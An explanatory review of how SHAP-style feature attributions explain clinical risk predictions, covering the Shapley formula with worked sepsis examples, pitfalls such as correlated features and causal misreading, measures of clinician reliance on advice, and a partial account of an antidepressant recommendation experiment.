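# How clinicians use SHAP-style explanations of clinical risk predictions

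## Clinical risk scores and how SHAP explains them

Hospitals use computer models to calculate risk scores from a patient's electronic record, such as the chance that the patient has sepsis or will return within a month of going home. Many of these models also show which patient features raised or lowered the score. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for calculating these contributions. The explanations are meant to help doctors and nurses judge whether to believe a prediction. To assess whether they improve clinicians' decisions, readers need to know what the models compute, what the explanations show, and how experimenters measure whether people follow advice.

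### What the models predict

A tabular clinical model makes predictions from a table of patient record data, with one row per patient and one column per feature, such as age, heart rate, creatinine or number of earlier admissions. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 studies of machine-learning models for surgical patients. Of these, 178 used tables, 17 used time series such as ECG traces, and seven used free text. The most common preoperative inputs were demographics, existing illnesses, medical history, laboratory results and details of the procedure. Only about a third of the studies used any explanation method.

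A clinical risk model's output depends on its purpose. A sepsis model estimates the chance that a patient has or is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A deterioration model estimates the chance that a hospital patient will worsen and need intensive care or die. A readmission model estimates the chance that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. A treatment-selection model compares options, such as which of several antidepressants is most likely to help a particular patient.

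Some clinical scores are simple sums of points, so a clinician can see at a glance where the total came from. Many newer models are ensembles of decision trees, which are hundreds of small yes-or-no flowcharts whose outputs the computer combines. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found that gradient boosted trees, one type of ensemble, beat both linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets, covering death over twenty years, progression of kidney disease and the length of hospital procedures. Nobody can work out the reason for a prediction by reading so many trees, so a separate calculation has to provide the explanation.

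Predicting a risk is a different task from recommending a treatment. PREVENT and QRISK, for example, estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describe these scores as supporting the decision to start preventive medication. The risk figure alone doesn't show how much a drug would help a patient or whether the patient wants it. A recommendation needs an estimate of what would happen under each option and a judgment of how much each outcome matters. In the antidepressant pilot *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, that meant weighting predicted benefits against side-effect risks. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, distinguished three kinds of information: risk predictions,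 predictions that depend on the chosen plan, and recommended plans.

Mistaking a forecast for a reason to change treatment can do harm. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of complications, because doctors typically treat patients with asthma aggressively. The low number may be about right as a forecast under usual care, but it would be dangerous to treat these patients less because of it.

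### The Shapley formula

SHAP is based on a method from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s to divide a joint payout fairly among players who contributed unequally. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) repeats the analogy in which each feature is a player and the prediction is the payout. Strictly, SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a reference prediction, usually the average prediction over some set of patients. A feature's SHAP value is its share of that difference.

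Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its name and its general form. For feature *i*, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction in front weights this change by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The result is the average change in the prediction when feature *i* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the patient's features one at a time.

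An example with two features shows how SHAP works. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for a patient without using lactate (a blood marker that rises when the circulation is failing) or respiratory rate. The predicted risk is 22% with lactate alone, 16% with respiratory rate alone, and 40% with both. The two features can be added in either order, and SHAP averages each feature's contribution over both orders, giving them equal weight.

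| Order | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 12 points (10 to 22) | 18 points (22 to 40) |
| Respiratory rate first | 24 points (16 to 40) | 6 points (10 to 16) |
| Average: the SHAP value | 18 points | 12 points |

The values add up to the prediction: 10 + 18 + 12 = 40.

The averaging matters because the two features reinforce each other. Separately they would add 12 and 6 points, for a total of 18, but together they add 30. The other 12 points come from the combination of high lactate and fast breathing, and the formula splits them equally between the two features. Someone who sees only the final values of 18 and 12 cannot tell that the features interacted. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point in general terms and offer a further calculation, SHAP interaction values, that reports the joint effect separately.

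Shapley values average over different orders of the features, whereas an older shortcut for trees follows only the order in which the tree tests them. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too little credit to features near the root, and that a model can be changed so that a feature matters more while its score goes down. This cannot happen with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties at once: the values sum exactly to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs.

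Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so to get a prediction based on lactate alone, SHAP averages the model's output over plausible values of the other features. Many implementations draw those values as if the features were independent, which they rarely are in a sick patient. The number of feature groups also grows quickly, from four with two features to more than a billion with thirty, so for most models the software estimates SHAP values from a sample of groups. For tree-based models, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values quickly. They estimated that the older sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for their kidney dataset.

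For a linear score, under the same independence assumption, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value, which a clinician could calculate by hand. If each extra unit of lactate adds 2 points of risk and the patient has a lactate of 4.0 against an average of 1.5, the SHAP value for lactate is 5 points. For a patient with average lactate, it is zero, however heavily the score depends on lactate.

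### What the clinician sees

An attribution explanation shows how much each input feature raised or lowered one prediction. The simplest version is a bar chart with one bar per feature, pointing right if the feature raised the risk and left if it lowered it. For the patient above, it would have two bars, of 18 and 12 points. Such a chart can easily leave out the reference prediction, and then the reader can see that lactate counted for more but not the starting risk from which the bars are measured.

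The SHAP documentation page *waterfall plot* describes a chart that starts at the bottom with the model's average output and moves up row by row to the patient's prediction. Red bars show features that raise the output, and blue bars show those that lower it. SHAP sorts the rows by size and combines the smallest at the bottom, showing at most ten rows by default. In the example, a red bar for respiratory rate would run from 10% to 22%, and a red bar for lactate above it would run from 22% to 40%. The 22% where the bars meet is a running total, not the model's output with respiratory rate alone, which is 16%. It equals the output with lactate alone, but only by coincidence.

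Real charts usually contain both colours, because some features raise the prediction and others lower it. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a heart disease model on 1,189 records with 11 features and drew the waterfall chart for one patient. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 0.15, and the slope of a segment of the exercise ECG raised it by 0.14. All the features together put the patient about 19 percentage points below the average.

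That chart used probabilities, but SHAP values for many models are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. This is the default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Converting the four risks in the sepsis example to log-odds and repeating the averaging gives lactate 1.09 and respiratory rate 0.70. These values are awkward to use on a ward because the same value changes the probability by different amounts for different patients. Adding 1.09 raises a 10% risk to about 25% and a 50% risk to 75%, but a 90% risk only to 96%. If a display doesn't label its values as log-odds, readers may mistake the bars for percentage points.

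### Other ways of explaining a prediction

Few experiments have shown clinicians true SHAP values, so this section also covers alternatives. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They need not sum to the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and they can differ a good deal from SHAP values. For the heart patient just described, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LIME gave chest pain type a value of only −0.02 and attributed most of the downward pull to the absence of angina during exercise.

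Integrated Gradients suits neural networks. It moves from a baseline input to the patient's actual values in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

A ranked feature list gives the most influential features in order, often without the size of their effects and sometimes without the direction. A nurse can read it in seconds, but cannot tell from "heart rate, age, sodium" whether the heart rate raised or lowered the predicted risk.

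A counterfactual explanation gives changes to the inputs that would change the prediction. For example, the patient would have fallen below the alert threshold with a lactate of 1.5 instead of 4.0. This describes the model's behaviour and does not show that lowering the lactate would help the patient.

Rule-based explanations are if-then statements. Padmanabhan and colleagues give an example from heart disease: if age is over 60, chest pain is of type 4 and the ECG slope is of type 2, add 1.2 to the risk. In some systems these rules are the model itself, while in others a second program derives them afterwards from a model that isn't rule-based.

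### Measuring whether people follow advice

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask clinicians whether they trust it, understand it or would use it. These self-reports don't measure reliance, which *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines as the action a person takes, not a feeling or an attitude. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this motive alongside trust. In one triage experiment, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians moved about a third of the way towards the advice while giving the computer models a median trust score of 4 out of 10.

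To observe reliance, experimenters commonly let a participant decide first, then show the advice, then allow a revision. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed, 20 used this sequence. The cases in clinical experiments are often vignettes, written patient descriptions that stand in for real patients. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

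$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If a doctor rates a patient's urgency at 2 on a ten-point scale, sees a model's rating of 6, and settles on 5, the doctor has moved 3 of the 4 points towards the model's advice, so the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it entirely.

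The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that it becomes erratic when the two are close, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, a doctor who starts at 30%, sees advice of 31% and ends at 35% gets a meaningless score of 5. Researchers therefore have to decide how to handle such cases, and their choice slightly affects the averages.

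Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, most of them outside medicine. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser was described as low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Clinicians seem at least as willing to move. In Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave a cancer risk calculator about the same weight as their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, the weight was 0.44 for an algorithm's advice and 0.31 for another clinician's. An explanation beside a risk score could work like a favourable description of the adviser, suggesting competence whatever the explanation contains.

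A high weight is good only if the advice is right. In the earlier example, the doctor who moved from 2 to 5 had a weight of 0.75 regardless of the patient's true urgency. If the true urgency was 6, the advice reduced the doctor's error from 4 points to 1. If it was 2, the doctor's initial rating was exactly right and the advice led to an error of 3 points.

The two most important terms in this field are overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions such as whether to admit a patient, researchers can count both, but what the clinician would have decided without the advice still matters. A doctor who was already going to send a patient home wrongly, and received the same wrong advice, makes the same mistake as a doctor who correctly planned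 to admit the patient but changed course because of the model. Schemmer and colleagues argue that only the second case should count as a failure of reliance. They exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer. In the rest, they measure how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a correct first answer keep it despite wrong advice. Many studies instead count every case of following wrong advice, which includes mistakes clinicians would have made without the model. A no-advice condition, in which clinicians decide without model output, shows how common those mistakes are.

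### The four cells

An explanation can make reliance better or worse, and a test of overreliance needs four combinations to tell which.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | How often clinicians accept good advice | Whether the explanation makes them accept it more often |
| **Advice is wrong** | How often clinicians accept bad advice | Whether the explanation makes them accept it more or less often |

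The decisive comparison is in the bottom row, between wrong advice with an explanation and the same wrong advice without one. If the wrong advice differs between the two groups, one error may be easier to spot. A study that compares explained advice only with no advice cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. If all the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement.

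Overall accuracy can be misleading, because an explanation can raise it without making doctors better at spotting the model's errors. In an invented example, a model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without an explanation, doctors follow the advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so they decide correctly in 62 cases (56 where they follow right advice and 6 where they reject wrong advice). If an explanation raises that rate to 80% for both right and wrong advice, they decide correctly in 68 cases (64 + 4), but they also accept 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 14. At a hospital where the same model is right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same explanation lowers the number of correct decisions from 46 to 44.

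Following a good model is arguably sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue along these lines in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If a model is right in 90% of similar cases and the doctor in 60%, the doctor should expect to do better by following the model, and calling this overreliance afterwards judges the doctor by information that nobody had at the time. The paper proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and dividing the shortfall into loss from following the model too often or too seldom overall and loss from following it in the wrong cases. This is a fair criticism of any verdict on a single decision. It applies less to the bottom row of the table, where two groups get identical wrong advice at identical odds and only the explanation differs. But it does mean that a rise in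 overreliance has to be weighed against any gain in the top row.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside the clinical literature, written explanations did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference is well within chance, and the confidence interval runs from a 31% fall in the odds of overriding to a 20% rise.

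Other experiments had different results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations reduced overreliance when tasks were difficult, and reduced it more when they made the system's mistake easier to see. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies of explanations that attribute a single prediction to its features. These explanations improved appropriate reliance in two studies, worsened it in two and made no difference in one. The type of task probably explains some of this variation, and the participants may too. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, who had little expertise to help them recognize a wrong answer.

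## What an attribution can and cannot tell a clinician

An attribution can help a clinician reject a wrong prediction only if wrong predictions tend to come with attributions that look wrong. There are good reasons to expect this of clinical models that use tabular data, but it can fail for several technical reasons.

### The case for showing the drivers

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that attributions are easier to interpret for patient records than for scans. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when software highlights part of a scan, the doctor has to guess what the model detected there. Glucose level and body-mass index have clear meanings, so a doctor who sees them at the top of a list of influential features can judge whether they are sensible reasons for the prediction. The doctor can also weigh the list against other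 findings, as doctors already do when a scan suggests infection and the blood markers don't.

A SHAP chart can help clinicians catch errors and decide what to check first. If someone typed a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0, a very long lactate bar would draw attention to the mistake. A doctor who sees that a worrying blood result lowered the predicted risk has a specific reason to distrust a reassuring score. When oxygen saturation has the longest bar, a nurse can check the patient's breathing first.

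The chart may also show that a prediction depends on an irrelevant feature. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths among intensive care patients in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Tests on past records would not expose the problem, because priests do visit dying patients and the feature makes the predictions more accurate. But if visiting patterns changed, the model could misjudge patients whose condition was the same as before. Finding this problem took a closer look at the model, which is a job for developers at least as much as for a doctor with one patient's chart.

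Some evidence suggests that the longest bar can show staff where to look. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied models that predict whether an adult ward patient will trigger a hospital's red-flag alarm within eight hours. For correct predictions, they compared the top feature with the vital sign that later set off the alarm. SHAP's top feature matched in 48% of cases for boosted trees and 69% for a neural network. In many of the mismatches, the top feature was administrative, such as length of stay. Excluding those cases raised the match rate to between 75% and 80%. The comparison left out every false alarm, so it can't show whether a doctor could recognize one from its SHAP bars.

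### A patient who has had a seizure

In the sepsis example, the model predicts a risk of 40%, of which lactate contributes 18 points and respiratory rate 12. Suppose the patient doesn't have sepsis but had a seizure shortly before the blood test. Violent muscle contractions release lactate, and the patient breathes fast to compensate for the acid. Lactate and breathing rate usually settle within an hour or two. The model has no input for seizures, so it gives the same 40% and the same bars as for a patient whose circulation is failing.

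An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it fits what a doctor knows about the disease. Neither property makes the prediction correct for the patient. Here the bars are faithful, and they are plausible because high lactate and fast breathing are textbook signs of sepsis. Yet the prediction is wrong, and nothing in the display shows that. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation may be persuasive while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

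An attribution is persuasive partly because of what clinicians add to it. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) points out that a ranked list of variables, even a mathematically faithful one, lacks the account of the disease process that clinicians use to check a prediction. Clinicians have to add that account themselves, and they can easily turn "lactate, respiratory rate" into a story about failing circulation.

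The chart helps a doctor who knows about the seizure, because it shows that much of the score comes from lactate, but it doesn't show how much to lower the score. Subtracting the lactate bar from 40% leaves 22%, but the model's prediction without lactate is 16%. These differ because the respiratory rate bar includes half of the two features' joint effect. If the seizure also explains the fast breathing, the estimate should return to about 10%. The 16% also applies to a patient whose lactate is unknown, not to one whose lactate is normal.

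Looking for odd bars can also lead a doctor to dismiss right predictions, because those can have odd bars too. In a hypothetical example, a model raises 100 alerts, of which 80 are right. The bars look odd in 10% of the right alerts and 30% of the wrong ones, so a doctor would see 14 odd charts, 8 of them for right alerts. Dismissing all 14 would remove 6 false alarms but lose 8 real cases, and another 14 false alarms would get through because their bars look sensible. The argument for using the bars to catch errors therefore depends on how often wrong predictions look odd and how often right ones do, and nobody can work out either rate from the formula.

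### Why a long bar is not a treatment target

A SHAP value describes a change in the prediction, whereas a treatment decision depends on how much the patient's outcome would change if a doctor altered something. The two are easy to confuse. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a sepsis alert with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The explanation shows only that the model associates low blood pressure with sepsis, though a clinician could easily conclude that sepsis made the patient's pressure drop. That may be true, but bleeding or a new drug could have lowered it instead.

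Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients so that they knew the true causes of kidney disease in the data. They trained boosted trees to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription, then computed SHAP values. The model performed well on 100,000 new simulated patients. It gave a patient with the disease a higher risk than one without it 80% of the time, and its risk estimates matched the observed rates.

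Insulin ranked as the strongest feature, although it had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused kidney disease and also led doctors to prescribe insulin. The model had a column for insulin but none for diabetes, so it used insulin as a stand-in. The SHAP values correctly reflected the model's reliance on insulin. A doctor who stopped the insulin would lower the predicted risk without changing the kidney disease, and would probably make the patient's health worse.

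Smoking ranked last, although it damaged the kidneys by raising blood pressure. Once the model had the blood pressure, smoking added little information. Older patients got lower predictions, although age raised the risk of kidney disease in the simulated population. This happened because the data contained only people in hospital. Older people are there for many reasons, while a younger person in hospital is more likely to have kidney disease. The pattern was real in that hospital and useful for prediction.

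The age result weakens the error-checking argument, because a doctor who saw that bar would reasonably suspect a fault even though the model was working as intended. Carriero and colleagues conclude that an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean the model is bad. Simpler models have the same problem, since reading a regression coefficient as a causal effect requires assumptions that typically hold for at most one variable in the model. SHAP's own documentation includes the same warning, on a page titled *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*.

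Hospital records further complicate attributions because they partly reflect what the staff were thinking. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, lists the five strongest features overall for three models that predict deterioration, each explained by a different method. Deep Taylor decomposition, the method in the last column, passes a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

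| Rank | Boosted trees, SHAP | Regression, coefficients | Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic blood pressure | Number of systolic pressure readings | Number of measured events |
| 4 | Number of recorded vital signs | Number of respiratory rate readings | Number of recorded vital signs |
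| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic blood pressure | Oxygen saturation |

Every column includes at least one count of how often staff measured something. Nurses take more readings when a patient worries them, so these counts partly record the nurses' concern. In the same hospital group's model of children's readmissions, the number of different laboratory tests ranked second in the SHAP list. A count like this can predict well, but ordering fewer tests would not make a child healthier. The score is also not fully independent of the staff's judgment. If a worried nurse takes extra readings and those readings raise the score, a team that treats the higher score as confirmation of the worry is counting the same evidence twice.

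### Reference patients and correlated features

The size of a bar depends on which patients' average is used as the starting point. In the linear score described earlier, each unit of lactate adds 2 points of risk, so a patient with a lactate of 4.0 gets a bar of +5 points against an average of 1.5. Against intensive care patients with an average of 3.5, the bar is +1. Against patients in septic shock with an average of 6.0, it is −4 and changes colour. The model, the patient and the predicted risk are the same in all three cases. All three charts are correct, but each compares the patient with a different group, so a chart that does not name the group is incomplete.

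Developers also have to choose how to fill in the features that the calculation treats as missing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley calculation that differ in this choice. Some use zero or the mean. Others draw values from past cases, either ignoring what is known about the present case or favouring cases that resemble it. Even a single version can give different answers on different runs if the software uses random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a lending example in which two runs on the same model and applicant gave different features as the main reasons for a refusal.

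Correlated features make attributions even harder to interpret. For example, systolic and mean blood pressure rise and fall together. Suppose, for simplicity, that either can be calculated exactly from the other, and that low pressure adds 10 points to a patient's risk. Models that make identical predictions for every real patient could still divide those 10 points differently between the bars for the two measurements.

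| Model | Systolic pressure | Mean pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses systolic pressure only | 10 points | 0 points |
| Uses both equally | 5 points | 5 points |
| Uses mean pressure only | 0 points | 10 points |

These figures come from the version of SHAP that fills in each feature independently. It follows the model closely, but does so by running it on impossible patients, such as one whose mean pressure is higher than the systolic. The version that respects correlations avoids such patients, but it gives each feature 5 points in all three models, so it credits mean pressure even in the model that uses only systolic pressure. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* describes this trade-off and proposes using medical knowledge to group related features. A single bar for blood pressure would show 10 points for all three models.

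*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when two features carry the same information, no ranking of individual features can be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Retraining can produce an equally good model that ranks the two features the other way round, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Keeping the ranking stable means treating the two features as tied, which makes it incomplete. The proof, which the researchers checked by computer, applies to a feature's importance across a whole dataset, not to its bar for one patient. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed in this way.

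*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found the same instability among the models in an ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors by SHAP in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cut the share of flipped rankings to below 1%. But if the hospital runs only one of those models, the average doesn't describe the model that produced the patient's score.

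### The disagreement problem

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the "disagreement problem". Similarly, a single method can explain the same prediction differently for two equally accurate models. This can happen when a model is retrained or when the two models are of different types.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two tree-based models usually ranked features similarly, but a tree-based model and a linear one often did not. This is because a tree-based model can account for combinations of features. In the sepsis example, it can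 add extra risk when high lactate and fast breathing occur together, whereas a linear model gives lactate the same bar however fast the patient is breathing. Collecting more data doesn't remove this difference, because the linear model still can't represent the combination.

Brankovic and colleagues measured how often explanation methods agreed on individual patients for two hospital-record models, the deterioration model described above and one that predicts children's readmission within 30 days. They compared SHAP on boosted trees, SHAP on a neural network and deep Taylor decomposition on the neural network, using only cases that the models had predicted correctly. For deterioration, all three agreed on the top feature for 84% of patients, on the top two, in either order, for 20%, and on the top three for less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top feature for 55% of patients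 and on the top two for less than 1%.

The direction of the bars was more consistent, at least for the longest ones. SHAP values for the two kinds of model agreed on whether the leading feature raised or lowered the risk in 99% of deterioration cases and 97% of readmission cases. Across all features, agreement fell to 58% for deterioration and 41% for readmission.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Oxygen saturation, oxygen flow and respiratory rate are all signs of trouble with breathing, and a doctor would probably respond in much the same way whichever came first. Disagreement is less likely to be harmless for readmission, where the lists mix earlier admissions, laboratory tests and how the child was admitted. On these figures, a display that names one main driver of deterioration is fairly robust, but a ranking of three mostly reflects the developers' choice of model and method.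 A doctor who sees only one chart cannot tell that the ranking depends on those choices.

### Is validation enough?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of this kind cannot justify decisions about individual patients. Holm sets out their reasoning in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023). A heat map shows which part of a scan influenced the model's output, but not what about that part influenced it. The doctor fills this "interpretability gap", and since people tend to confirm what they already believe, the doctor is likely to assume that the model responded to what the doctor sees there. On this view, explanations can help developers examine a system, but trust in its output should rest on "thorough and rigorous validation"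 in many different populations, with evidence that patients do better. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if randomized trials show that they work.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap is mainly a problem for images, because a feature such as glucose has a known meaning. They are right that this makes the gap smaller, but the seizure patient shows that some of it remains. The bar is labelled lactate, but the doctor still has to work out why the lactate is high.

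Their stronger reply is that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They should validate every model and can then decide separately whether an explanation is worth having. Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date, and a model may become unreliable when the data change. An explanation could help developers discard a clinically absurd model before anyone pays for a trial. To the objection about confirmation bias, they reply that researchers also misuse p-values, and the usual remedy is training rather than giving up statistics. These are good reasons for developers and auditors to inspect attributions. They give less support to showing a bar chart to a doctor who has two minutes to consider a single patient. Abgrall and colleagues report that people using models that emphasize explainability seem less able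 to notice and correct major errors.

Holm defends explanations on different grounds. Doctors are supposed to decide together with patients, and that requires reasons. If an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, telling her that the system is usually right is not enough for an informed choice. Holm also answers the complaint that simplified explanations must be false by pointing out that the ideal gas law is a simplification and still explains how gases behave. The breast operation example is persuasive that the patient needs reasons, but she needs to know why this operation would serve her better than the alternatives. That is a causal question, and SHAP values for an ordinary risk model don't answer it.

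Validation can show that an alert is right for, say, 80% of patients like those in the study, but not that a particular patient has just had a seizure. The doctor needs the patient's history to learn that, whether or not the alert comes with a chart.

### An audit of SHAP variants with human users

Researchers often score explanation methods by computer, for instance by removing the top features and checking how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether these scores predict which explanations help people. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews. Each review showed a real model's risk score, which was sometimes wrong, either alone or with a bar chart and short written reasons based on one of eight Shapley versions. The participants decided whether the case was a risk and rated their own confidence. The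 cases mostly concerned fraud, credit and income, with one dataset on maternal health, so the results apply to clinicians only by analogy.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy over showing the score alone. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and the estimates are uncertain enough to allow a moderate gain or loss. Three versions did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, with the largest increase, 58%, for the version that accounts for correlations between features. The computed scores were poor guides to both accuracy and confidence. Confidence was lower with charts that concentrated the credit on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to use.

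The accuracy of the model's score mattered much more than the choice of explanation. Participants' decisions became much less accurate as the score's error grew. They may have mostly followed the score, or the cases the model got wrong may also have been hard for people.

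## The antidepressant experiment and incorrect recommendations

Doctors choose antidepressants largely by trial and error. About two thirds of patients with major depression do not recover on their first drug, and a third have still not recovered after trying up to four. In *User-Centered Design for Antidepressant Prediction Models*, Jacobs quotes a clinician who often has four or five drugs to pick from and "not any great reason to choose among them". A model that predicts which drug will suit a patient could help, provided clinicians notice when it is wrong.

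Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how 220 US clinicians responded to right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations. The published figures show that wrong recommendations did harm, but they do not establish that explanations increased it, though readers often take the experiment as proof that explanations lead clinicians to accept wrong advice more often.

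### How the experiment worked

Of the 220 clinicians, 195 were psychiatrists, 18 worked in primary care and seven in other specialties. Half of the clinicians had prescribed antidepressants for ten years or more.

The researchers wrote five vignettes. Each gave the patient's name, age and employment status, how long the depression had lasted, and one drug that had failed. Each also mentioned one condition that should lead the doctor to avoid certain drugs and another that was irrelevant to the choice. In one vignette the patient had hypertensive heart disease, which makes venlafaxine a poor option.

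Each clinician answered 17 questions in random order. Five questions formed the no-advice condition, showing each vignette once without advice. Each of the other 12 showed a randomly chosen vignette with a recommendation. For every question, the clinician chose a drug and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. When there was a recommendation, they also rated how much it had helped.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but labelled each as the output of a different machine-learning model. Eight of the 12 were for a drug that experts had rated best for the patient, and four were for one they had rated worst. A clinician could in principle spot the wrong recommendations from the vignette. Jacobs gives the examples of mirtazapine, which is sedating, for a patient with fatigue, and bupropion for a suicidal patient, who needs a drug that is safer in overdose.

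The display listed five drugs, with the recommended one at the top. When the recommendation was wrong, the other four drugs were still reasonable. Each drug had two scores, one for the chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months and one for the risk of dropping out. The top drug always scored 0.70 to 0.80 for staying and 0.01 to 0.11 for dropping out, so its scores looked equally good whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

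Clinicians saw each recommendation under one of four conditions.

| Condition | What accompanied the recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the list of drugs and their scores |
| Placebo | A statement that the recommendations used the patients' diagnosis codes |
| Feature-based | Four aspects of the patient's medical history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction |
| Heuristic-based | Prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for insomnia |

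The placebo explanation was meant to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. The feature-based condition comes closest to a SHAP chart, but its four items were hand-made highlights, not SHAP values. Each clinician saw every condition three times, twice with a correct recommendation and once with an incorrect one.

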